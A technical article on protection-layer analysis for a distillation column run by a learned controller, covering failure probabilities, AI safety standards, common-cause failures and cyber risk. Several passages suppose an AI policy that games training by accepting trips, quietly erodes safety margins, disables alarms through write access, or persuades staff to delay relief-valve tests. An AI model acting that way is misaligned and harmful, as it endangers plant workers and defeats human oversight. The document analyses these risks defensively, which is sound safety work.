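The company could claim less credit for the controller. Ten successes in ten surges give a 95% upper limit of 0.26 on the failure probability, which would lower the safety function's required factor from 100 to 26. A Bayesian analyst who starts by treating all failure probabilities as equally likely would estimate an average failure probability of 1 ÷ (n + 2) after n successes and no failures, or 0.1 after eight successes. LOPA normally uses average failure probabilities, so this estimate is defensible, but it is much less cautious than the 95% limit.

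A surge counts as a demand only if it would have endangered the column without the policy's response. If the pressure stays safe in a simulator replay with the water valve held still, the surge wasn't a demand.

### Why good control is not a test of protection

Only a serious surge places a demand on the policy as a protection layer, so the thousands of valve adjustments it makes in a year without one don't count as successful responses to demands. The policy could keep the pressure within 0.05 bar of its target all year and still respond wrongly to a surge.

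Ordinary operation is better evidence of how a PID controller will respond to large errors than of how a neural network will, because the PID formula is the same for small and large errors. If the proportional part opens the valve by 10 percentage points for an error of 0.05 bar, it opens it by 20 for an error of 0.1 bar, up to the valve's limit. Engineers still need to check that a fully open valve is enough. A neural network's response to small errors doesn't determine its response to large ones. ISO/IEC point out that a model's output for inputs unlike its training data depends on untested generalization.

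Normal running does provide evidence about the hardware. If a control valve that moves all day sticks, the fault soon becomes apparent, while a valve that waits for an emergency can stay stuck until the next test. The pressure loop's sensor and valve may therefore be more dependable in a surge than those of a standby function tested once a year. The main uncertainty is what command the policy will send to the valve.

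### Do simulated surges count?

A computer that simulates one surge a minute can run 29 in about half an hour. ISO/IEC consider simulation an effective way to test AI systems in selected stressful conditions, but want the simulation tools validated first. Engineers have to show that the tools suit the purpose, can reveal faults, calculate correctly and reproduce real measurements. Physical tests then check effects that are hard to simulate, such as hardware delays in a feedback loop.

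With reinforcement learning, according to ISO/IEC, engineers may also have no reliable way to decide whether a given output is correct. For a surge, though, they can judge the outcome even if they may not know the best valve position at each moment, because a run passes if the pressure stays below 2.5 bar.

Simulated surges can count towards a failure probability if the company adds an allowance for failures that the simulator can't show. Suppose the sensor or the valve would fail in 2% of surges, and engineers are 95% sure that the simulator represents surges well. If it doesn't, the company assumes the worst case, in which the policy misses every real surge. The two allowances add up to 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.07, which leaves 0.03 of the 0.1 limit for policy failures that the simulator can show. To support that figure, the company needs 99 simulated surges without a miss, which take less than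 two hours to run. The runs have to cover realistic combinations of surge size, weather and condenser fouling.

A failure probability of at most 0.1 is much easier to support than a low initiating event frequency. A probability can't exceed 1, so a 5% chance that the simulator is wrong adds at most 0.05 to the failure probability. The same doubt could add any amount to the initiating event frequency, because a bad policy can start any number of accidents a year. The margin is still small, since if engineers were only 90% sure of the simulator, that doubt alone would use up the whole 0.1 in the worst case.

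A few staged surges on the real column would reduce the doubt. With the trip and the relief valve in service, operators could raise the steam flow by a safe amount and compare the pressure with the simulator's prediction. The surges would be too mild to count towards the 29 demands, but they would test the simulator as close to dangerous conditions as the site can safely get.

### A separate learned trip

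A learned trip has a narrower job than a policy because it only decides whether to shut off the steam. Its training also doesn't reward saving water. If a trip has three inputs with 100 possible values each, engineers could check all one million combinations. That is more thorough than any test of a policy with hundreds of inputs, although a trip that also used past readings would have far more combinations.

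If the company builds the trip in the BPCS, clause 9.3.2 limits its risk reduction factor to 10, and the trip counts as one of the layers allowed by clause 9.3.4. To claim a higher factor, the company has to build the trip as a safety instrumented function, and the rules for using a neural network in one are incomplete. According to ISO/IEC, established functional safety standards don't cover AI, and some forbid it. Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence* reports that IEC 61508-3, the general standard for safety software, recommends against AI above SIL 1 and makes no recommendation either way at SIL 1.

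Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig, who work on these standards, expect AI inside a safety instrumented function only "in rare cases" (*AI and Functional safety*, 2024). Using it there would require work that existing functional safety standards don't cover, such as preparing data, training, and watching for drift. They also propose a backup that can bring the plant to a safe state without AI.

A conventional SIL 1 function can reduce risk by a factor of 10 using well-understood methods, so a company would need a reason to prefer a neural network, such as a hazard that cannot be detected in time from any single measurement.

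### What official guidance allows

ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, covers both AI inside safety functions and conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment. It sorts uses of AI into levels by their effect on safety. The table adds examples from the column.

| Usage level | What the AI does | Example on the column |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Can make automatic decisions in a safety-related system | A learned trip |
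| A2 | Works in a safety-related system without making such decisions | A network that looks for faults in the trip's sensor |
| B1 and B2 | Helps engineers develop a safety-related system | Software that suggests tests for the trip |
| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | The policy that moves the water valve |
| D | Is outside the safety function and has no effect on it | A sales forecast made from a copy of the plant's data |

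ISO/IEC's example of Level C is a technique that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system, as a policy on the column does. Level C also includes AI that clearly reduces risk but whose failure is not critical to keeping the risk acceptable. A policy that helps with steam surges but receives no LOPA credit fits this description. It stops fitting if the company starts to rely on LOPA credit for the policy, because the policy's failure then becomes critical.

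For levels A to C, the report allows only offline training during development, so a policy that keeps learning in service doesn't qualify.

The report also divides the technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are sufficient for Class I. Class II needs additional methods, and no adequate methods were known for Class III in 2024. ISO/IEC expect deep learning models to be in Class II or III. A small trip network that engineers can test almost completely is more likely to qualify for Class II than a large policy.

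None of this is binding, because a technical report sets no mandatory requirements, according to the certification company Nemko. ISO and IEC are developing a successor, TS 22440, in three parts covering requirements, guidance and examples. BSI says a joint group of AI and functional safety experts is writing it. The comment period on the committee draft of Part 3, the examples, closed on 11 April 2026, according to the project page for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* says that Part 1 is for use with the applicable functional safety standards. The new specification is therefore unlikely to remove IEC 61511's limit of 10 on the risk reduction claimed for a BPCS layer.

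In broader guidance from December 2025, the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) and partners in five other countries wrote that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial control. One reason they give is that these models tend to invent plausible but false information. That reason doesn't apply to a small network that turns a pressure reading into a valve position, and it would be wrong to cite the sentence as a ban on learned controllers.

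Their advice on AI in general is milder. They warn that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions on its own and may not meet the safety standards required for certification. They recommend limiting active control by AI without a person involved, and having a way to return to conventional automation or manual operation. They note that some modern local controllers already run small trained models for tasks such as keeping equipment in a known safe state. The guidance is cautious about learned protection but doesn't rule it out.

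### Should one system optimize and protect?

In *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process*, Koelemij (2026) argues that an autonomous system should never be both optimizer and protector. Process safety assumes that every operator, controller and sensor will eventually be wrong, so protection has to work when the controller can't be trusted. Koelemij accepts AI control if the AI's authority is limited and people monitor, validate and can override it. Protection layers should remain deterministic and separately validated, and no optimizer should be able to change trip settings or bypass a safety function.

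The two roles conflict because a single fault, such as a corrupted objective, can affect both. Suppose an attacker, or an engineer by mistake, increases the policy's reward for saving water. The policy raises the average pressure in small steps that each look reasonable. Smaller surges can now endanger the column, so serious surges occur three times a year instead of once. The policy also opens the valve less readily, so it misses half of the serious surges instead of 1 in 10. The number it misses rises from 0.1 to 1.5 a year, a 15-fold increase. The LOPA table treats the surge frequency and the policy's failure probability as unrelated, but the corrupted objective increased both.

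The argument is weaker against some kinds of learned protection. A PID loop also runs the plant day to day, and the standard still allows it a factor of up to 10 against outside disturbances. Unlike the learned controller, though, a PID controller has no cost target to weigh against the pressure. A separate learned trip doesn't have one either, so its role as protection doesn't conflict with another role. Koelemij would still exclude it, wanting protection kept apart from adaptive or probabilistic decision-making. But a frozen network is deterministic and doesn't adapt, so the stronger objection is that its behaviour is hard to validate.

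### The best case for limited credit

A company is most likely to justify some credit for the policy if the surge starts outside the control system and the policy version is frozen. It also needs a written surge test that the version has passed, plant measurements that support the simulator, and a fixed limit on the average pressure. The site should record every real surge and, if the policy misses one, withdraw the credit until engineers find out why. Under those conditions, a failure probability between 0.1 and 0.3 is a reasonable engineering judgement.

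Engineers can usually get the same credit more easily by adding a conventional rule to the control system that opens the water valve fully whenever the pressure passes 2.35 bar, regardless of the policy's output. This rule is the column's equivalent of minimum fire. If calculations show that a fully open valve can contain the surge, the company can claim credit of up to a factor of 10 for the rule and none for the policy. The rule can use the loop's own sensor and valve, because neither caused the surge. A technician can test the rule in minutes, and retraining the network doesn't change it.

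Learned protection makes more sense where no simple rule gives the right response. Schaffer describes a fired heater that is short of oxygen. An inexperienced operator may add air, which can make the accumulated fuel explode. The correct response is generally to reduce the fuel slowly, but it can depend on how much unburned material has built up. Schaffer suggests a conventional alarm that combines several measurements to advise the operator. A network might recognize the situation earlier, but engineers would have to show that it does so in at least nine cases out of ten, including cases that have never occurred in the heater.

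## What could make the controller and the other layers fail together?

The LOPA result for the invented column is correct only if a loop failure leaves the operator, the safety function and the relief valve as reliable as before. A learned controller can weaken this assumption even if nobody changes the other layers.

### The standard's rules on separation

Clause 9.3.5 of IEC 61511 applies to scenarios that involve the BPCS twice, which is the most the standard allows. Each BPCS layer must be separate enough from the initiating source and from any other BPCS layer that anything they share doesn't compromise the claimed risk reduction. The clause doesn't specify how much separation that takes, but a note lists what to examine, including processors, input and output modules, field devices, networks, program databases, engineering tools, operator screens and bypass tools.

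According to a second note, a hot backup controller isn't independent of the primary one, because they share parts such as the backplane (the board that connects the cards), the firmware and the mechanism that switches between them. In his Kenexis podcast, Marszal adds that the backup takes over only if the system detects the primary's fault. True redundancy would require both controllers to do all the work continuously and compare results, which he considers unrealistic for PID loops. Two copies of a frozen network would be easier to compare, but the comparison would catch only hardware faults, because both copies would have the same design faults.

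Clause 9.4 requires the company to assess whether common cause failures, among all the layers or between them and the BPCS, are rare enough for the risk reduction it needs. The assessment must consider independence, diversity, physical separation and common causes, but it can usually be qualitative. Marszal says that a small group of instrument specialists often does the assessment after the LOPA, going through the credited layers one by one.

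### What dependence does to the frequency

Let f be the initiating event frequency, p the layer's ordinary failure probability, and b the probability that the initiating event also disables the layer. Then

frequency after the layer = f × (b + (1 − b) × p).

The first term covers events that disable the layer, and the second covers the remaining events, for which the layer fails with its usual probability p. With f = 0.1 per year and p = 0.1, the frequency is 0.01 per year if the failures are independent. It rises to 0.019 per year if b is 0.1 and to 0.055 per year if b is 0.5.

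The same formula works when one cause disables two layers together, with p as the product of their failure probabilities. The table applies both versions to the column. The table's last column keeps the original safety function, which fails 1 time in 10.

| b | Loop failures a year that get past the operator | Factor needed from an unaffected safety function | Rupture frequency if the cause disables the operator's response and the safety function together |
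|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 10 | once in 100,000 years |
| 0.01 | 0.011 | 11 | once in 50,000 years |
| 0.1 | 0.019 | 19 | once in 9,200 years |
| 0.5 | 0.055 | 55 | once in 2,000 years |

A value of 0.01 for b hardly matters for a layer that fails 1 time in 10, but it doubles the accident frequency for a pair of layers that should fail together only 1 time in 100. b therefore has to be smaller when the protection is better.

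Strictly, an analyst who needs this formula is no longer doing LOPA but using a small event tree. When the layers share several parts, a fault tree is safer, and Marszal recommends one whenever an analyst has to judge whether two BPCS layers are separate enough.

### The dispute over a shared processor

Marszal would let two BPCS layers share the processor if they have separate sensors, input cards, output cards and final elements. He bases this on fault trees he presented at a 2003 conference.

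A rough calculation shows why two such layers can reach a combined factor of 100 but three can't reach 1,000. Suppose each layer's own parts fail 9% of the time and the shared processor fails 1 time in 1,000. Two layers then fail together with a probability of about 0.09² + 0.001 = 0.0091, a factor of 110. Three layers give 0.09³ + 0.001 = 0.0017, a factor of about 580. Adding more layers can't raise the factor to 1,000, because the processor alone fails 1 time in 1,000.

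Bridges and colleagues are stricter and let two BPCS loops count as protection layers only if everything except the backplane is independent, including the processor cards. They say the updated standards require this but give no calculation. Marszal, who sits on a committee that works on those standards, reads them differently.

The disagreement has little effect on the numbers for a conventional loop. The column's loop fails 0.1 times a year, and the processor causes less than 0.001 failures a year, so b is below 0.01 even if every processor failure also silences the alarm. The stricter rule is still easier to audit, because an inspector can check it by counting cards instead of relying on a failure rate that can't be inspected.

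Marszal's argument works because the processor is the most reliable part of the loop. It doesn't extend to a neural network that two layers share. If the network gives both layers a wrong answer 1 time in 20, their combined factor can't exceed 20. A policy could also make the processor itself less reliable. If slow calculations froze the processor once in 100 years, and the loop still failed 0.1 times a year, b would be at least 0.1. Running the policy on its own computer would keep its calculations from freezing the processor.

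### Links that a learned controller can add

Little has been published on how learned controllers affect the other protection layers. The table separates what is documented about plants in general from what can be inferred about a learned policy.

| Link | Documented | Inferred for a learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Sensors in the same service can fail together, even with separate connections to the process | A policy with many inputs is more likely to use a sensor that another layer needs |
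| Model or data | Shared infrastructure can undermine independence | An alarm built on the policy's model misses the policy's mistakes |
| Write access | Engineering and bypass tools are recognised common causes | A policy that can change alarm limits can disable the alarm when it makes a mistake |
| Training | No direct evidence | A policy may learn that an occasional trip is worth the cost |
| Practice | Slow operator response raises the chance of damage | Operators get slower as the policy handles more upsets |

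#### Sensors and estimated measurements

Marszal gives the example of two flow transmitters, one for the control loop and one for the alarm. Even if they have separate connections to the pipe, the same fluid can plug both. A note to clause 9.4.2 makes the same point about relief valves and the sensors of a safety function. People can also cause such failures. Bridges and his co-authors mention miscalibrating several sensors at once, which reliability calculations for safety functions tend to omit.

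A PID controller on the column reads one pressure transmitter, and the alarm has its own. A policy that reads ten instruments may well read the alarm's transmitter too, because more data usually improves control. The earlier estimate for instrument faults that cause the policy to act wrongly was 0.03 loop failures a year. If the alarm's transmitter causes half of these, then 0.015 of the loop's 0.1 failures a year also keep the alarm from sounding. So b is 0.15, and the probability that the operator's response fails rises from 0.1 to 0.235.

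Engineers can find these cases in a simulator by failing one instrument at a time, noting whether the policy does something dangerous, and checking which other layers use that instrument.

Plants often use temperatures and pressures to estimate quantities that are slow or expensive to measure, such as the composition at the top of a column. An alarm on such an estimate may look separate from the policy on the drawings but depend on the same transmitters.

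#### Alarms built on the policy's model

A company that has trained a good model of the column may want to use it for alarms as well, such as warning operators when it predicts high pressure. If the model wrongly assumes that the condenser is clean, the policy leaves the water valve too far closed and the alarm predicts that the pressure will stay normal.

Policy failures make up half of the column's allowance of 0.1 loop failures a year. If the alarm misses all of them, b is 0.5. The operator's response then reduces risk by a factor of 1.8 instead of 10, so the safety function must provide a risk reduction factor of 55.

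No source measures this effect for a learned controller, but *Rethinking Industrial Resiliency* (Daida, 2026) warns more generally that shared power, networks, control systems and engineering workstations can "silently undermine" the independence of protection layers. A plain high-pressure alarm with its own transmitter avoids the problem, and the predictive alarm can run alongside it without LOPA credit.

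#### Write access

Marszal points out that a single switch that bypasses several devices is a common cause of failure, because someone may operate it by accident or leave it on too long. A policy with permission to change alarm limits or bypasses would be a similar common cause.

Suppose the column's alarm limit automatically stays 0.3 bar above the pressure target to avoid nuisance alarms. If the policy wrongly raises the target from 2.0 to 2.45 bar, the alarm limit moves to 2.75 bar, above the trip setpoint of 2.5 bar. The operator then gets no warning before the trip, so b is 1 for this kind of failure.

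Koelemij bans optimizers from changing trip settings. Engineers can enforce this ban with a one-way connection that lets the policy read data from the safety system but not write to it.

A shared engineering workstation could also make the controller and the safety system fail together. *Threat-based Security Controls to Protect Industrial Control Systems* (2025) describes three arrangements for the control and safety systems: fully separate networks, separate networks with a data link, and separate controllers on a common network. In some cases both systems also share an engineering workstation, which increases access to the safety system. If the column's engineers use that workstation to load a retrained policy every month, they could change the trip logic by mistake each time.

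#### Training that treats a trip as normal

Simulators used for reinforcement learning often end a run when the process reaches a limit, subtract a penalty from the score and start again. If the limit is the trip setpoint, training produces a policy that accepts trips whenever the gains elsewhere outweigh the penalty. Suppose a trip subtracts 100 points and running at higher pressure adds 2 points a day by saving cooling water. Training will then favour the higher pressure as long as trips are more than 50 days apart, which allows about seven a year.

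Frequent trips make the safety function part of normal operation, though they don't directly damage its independence. The policy also isn't trained above 2.5 bar, because every training run stops there. If the real trip fails, the policy will be operating at pressures outside its training, and it may keep the water valve closed.

Testing can hide a policy's habit of driving the pressure to the trip setpoint. An engineer who scores a tripped run as "ended safely" counts a demand on the safety function as a success. For LOPA, a run in which the policy does this should count as a loop failure, and the simulator should continue some runs with the trip disabled.

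#### Operators who lose practice

A policy that handles most upsets gives operators fewer chances to handle one, so their skills may be weakest when the policy fails. This is an inference about learned controllers, but published calculations show how much an operator's success depends on speed.

In *A Digital Twin-based Approach Supporting the Calculation of Cyber-Attack Success Probability*, Manzi, Iaiani and colleagues (2026) simulated a dangerous temperature rise at a hydrogen plant with the automatic shutdown unavailable. Damage occurred about 19 minutes after the first alarm. They treated both that interval and the operator's response time as normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 30% of its mean. The probability that damage occurred before the operator responded was 0.002 for an average response time of 2 minutes, about 0.1 for 10 minutes, and about 0.86 for 30 minutes.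 They name limited training as one possible cause of delay.

On the column, the operator has about ten minutes between the alarm and the trip. By the same method, an operator who takes five minutes on average is too late about 7% of the time, and one who takes eight minutes is too late about 30% of the time. With the slower operator, the safety function's required factor would rise from 10 to 30. Regular drills would help that operator, but a colleague from the same shift could not count as a second layer, because Bridges and his co-authors allow each work group to appear only once in a scenario.

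### When the cause is deliberate

In an accident, b measures coincidence or a shared weakness. An attacker can choose to disable several layers at once, so the layers' separate failure histories are little help in estimating b. *Assessing Cyber Risks in Hydropower Systems Through HAZOP and Bow-Tie Analysis* (2026) finds that a conventional HAZOP already includes the individual deviations in such an attack, but that their coordination and timing are different. Redundancy alone is therefore not enough, and the study recommends independent checks that don't rely on the same infrastructure as the control loop.

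The concern has become more pressing since 2017, when malware written specifically for process safety systems appeared (ISAGCA, *Cyber-Related Process Hazard Analysis*, 2020).

Clause 8.2.4, added to IEC 61511 in 2016, requires a security risk assessment of the safety instrumented system. In another Kenexis episode, Marszal explains that the assessment must describe the devices covered, the threats that could exploit their weaknesses, and the likely consequences. It must also address every phase from design to maintenance, determine what further risk reduction is needed, and record the measures taken.

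A note allows the company to combine this with a security assessment of the whole control system. Marszal considers the combination essential. He argues that disabling the safety system alone generally doesn't cause an accident, because something else must start one. For a learned controller, that means assessing the policy and the trip together.

The clause is ten years old, but practice lags behind it. Processing Magazine's *Silent failure* (2026) reports that companies commonly treat the assessment as an IT matter and that HAZOPs rarely cover cyber weaknesses. *Automatic Risk Management* (Bhosale, 2026) observes that current methods treat safety and security separately and depend on manual work. Guidance is available, and *Effective Cybersecurity Risk Assessment Approach for Integrating in Process Safety Management* (Tanabe and Miyake, 2025) cites methods from the ISA technical report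 TR84.00.09 and the Center for Chemical Process Safety.

### Cyber LOPA and what followed

*A Modified Layer of Protection Analysis for Cyber-Physical Systems Security* identified mathematical assumptions in LOPA that security attacks violate. The Cyber LOPA method of 2020 includes attacks in the calculation, so that engineers can trade the reliability of a safety function against its security. Its case study is a process reactor controlled by an industrial testbed.

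The idea can be written for the column with two extra terms. Let a be the number of successful attacks a year that make the loop fail dangerously, and s the chance that such an attack also disables the safety function. Assume the attack also silences the alarm, so the operator gets no credit against it, but can't affect the relief valve. The column then meets its target if

0.01 × [0.1 × 0.1 × p + a × (s + (1 − s) × p)] ≤ 0.00001,

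where p is the safety function's ordinary failure probability. The first term in the brackets covers accidental loop failures and the second covers attacks.

Suppose a is 0.01 per year, or one successful attack in 100 years. If attacks never reach the safety function, the function needs a risk reduction factor of 20 instead of 10. If 5% of them do, it needs 39. At 10%, no safety function is reliable enough, because the attacks that disable it already account for the whole target frequency. The company then has to spend on security or on a layer that attacks can't reach. Conventional LOPA can't show this limit because it has no term for s, the fraction of attacks that reach the safety function.

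The weakness is that someone has to supply values for a and s. Iaiani, Tugnoli and Cozzani (2025), in *Introduction of quantitative approaches supporting cybersecurity risk assessment*, divide the likelihood into the probability that someone attempts an attack and the probability that the attempt succeeds. They think risk analysts can estimate the probability of success, but that estimating the probability of an attempt needs intelligence and socio-political expertise. They also note that the main industrial security standards, ISA/IEC 62443, prescribe no specific method for estimating either.

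Later work has mostly elaborated the framework. Daida proposes a version of LOPA for a centrifuge in a polyethylene plant, using a standard severity score for software vulnerabilities. Converting that score into a frequency for LOPA requires a further assumption. Sabuj, Robertson and colleagues (2026) apply a related method to a refinery's distillation column and its overhead receiver, ranking four categories of threat. Yuan, Reniers and Yang (2025), in *Dynamic and integrated safety and security barrier management*, put accidents and attacks into one Bayesian network and update it as new data arrive. Their attack likelihoods still rely heavily on expert judgement because industry and the literature offer too little data.

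### Three ways to treat a manipulated policy

A policy can work against the plant because an outsider altered it or because training gave it a harmful objective. Koelemij warns that such a system may appear normal while it gradually reduces the plant's safety margins. A clean operating record is then poor evidence of safety, because the zero-failure bound assumes a constant failure rate, and a policy that causes harm only under particular conditions could run for years without encountering them.

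A company can estimate a frequency for manipulation anyway. The estimate fits the LOPA table and lets the company compare spending on security with spending on hardware, but it also invites false confidence. If the company guesses that manipulation happens once in 100 years and adds it to the other loop failures, the total rises only from 0.1 to 0.11 a year, which makes manipulation look like a minor problem. Nobody can check the guess, and attackers may change their plans as soon as the plant changes its defences.

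Another approach is to treat the attack as certain. According to Manzi and colleagues, analysts often set the attack frequency to one, so that the result is the risk if an attack takes place. This avoids guessing the frequency and is useful for comparing designs, as in their calculation of operator response times. But a probability per attack can't be compared with a tolerable frequency per year unless the company assumes a number of attacks a year. Assuming one a year for every scenario would make the risk at many plants look intolerable. The approach also leaves the other layers' failure probabilities unchanged, which is too optimistic if the same attack can reach them.

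The third treatment is to check whether the layers the policy cannot affect are sufficient by themselves. Marszal and Jim McGlone developed a similar screening method called Security PHA Review. The team reviews the existing HAZOP and checks whether someone could trigger the cause and defeat every safeguard through a network. If so, the company adds a safeguard that no one can defeat through a network, such as a spring-loaded valve or a purely electrical or pneumatic trip, or it raises the required security level. IEC 62443 has four such levels, and Marszal suggests the third or fourth where several people could die.

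Marszal's screen needs no attack frequency or judgment about the policy's intent, so retraining doesn't invalidate it. But the one safeguard that survives may be too weak. The column would pass because a network can't disable its relief valve, yet that valve fails 1 time in 100. With the loop failing 0.1 times a year, the valve alone would allow a rupture once in 1,000 years, 100 times the tolerable frequency. A stricter screen would require the layers that a network can't reach to meet the target on their own.

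The table shows what each treatment demands of the column's trip.

| Treatment | Loop failures a year | Other layers credited | Factor needed from the trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate manipulation at once in 100 years | 0.11 | Operator and relief valve | 11 |
| Assume manipulation once a year | 1 | Operator and relief valve | 100 |
| Credit only layers beyond reach | 0.1 | Relief valve | 100, from a trip beyond reach |
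| Assume it once a year and credit only layers beyond reach | 1 | Relief valve | 1,000, from a trip beyond reach |

The third treatment is the easiest to defend when a rupture could kill people, because a reviewer can check it from drawings and access permissions. The first is better used to test how much the answer depends on the guess.

A layer is beyond the AI system's reach only if the system cannot affect it indirectly either. Koelemij lists delayed maintenance among the ways a manipulated system could erode safety. If an AI system persuades the site to test the relief valve every two years instead of every year, the valve's failure probability roughly doubles, even though no network connects to it. The AI system should therefore have no influence over the test intervals for these layers.

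A factor of 1,000 is also hard to achieve in practice. Bridges and his co-authors warn that human errors, such as leaving a function in bypass, can reduce SIL 3 to SIL 1. For the column, the mechanical stop on the water valve may be a better choice because it works regardless of the policy's objective.
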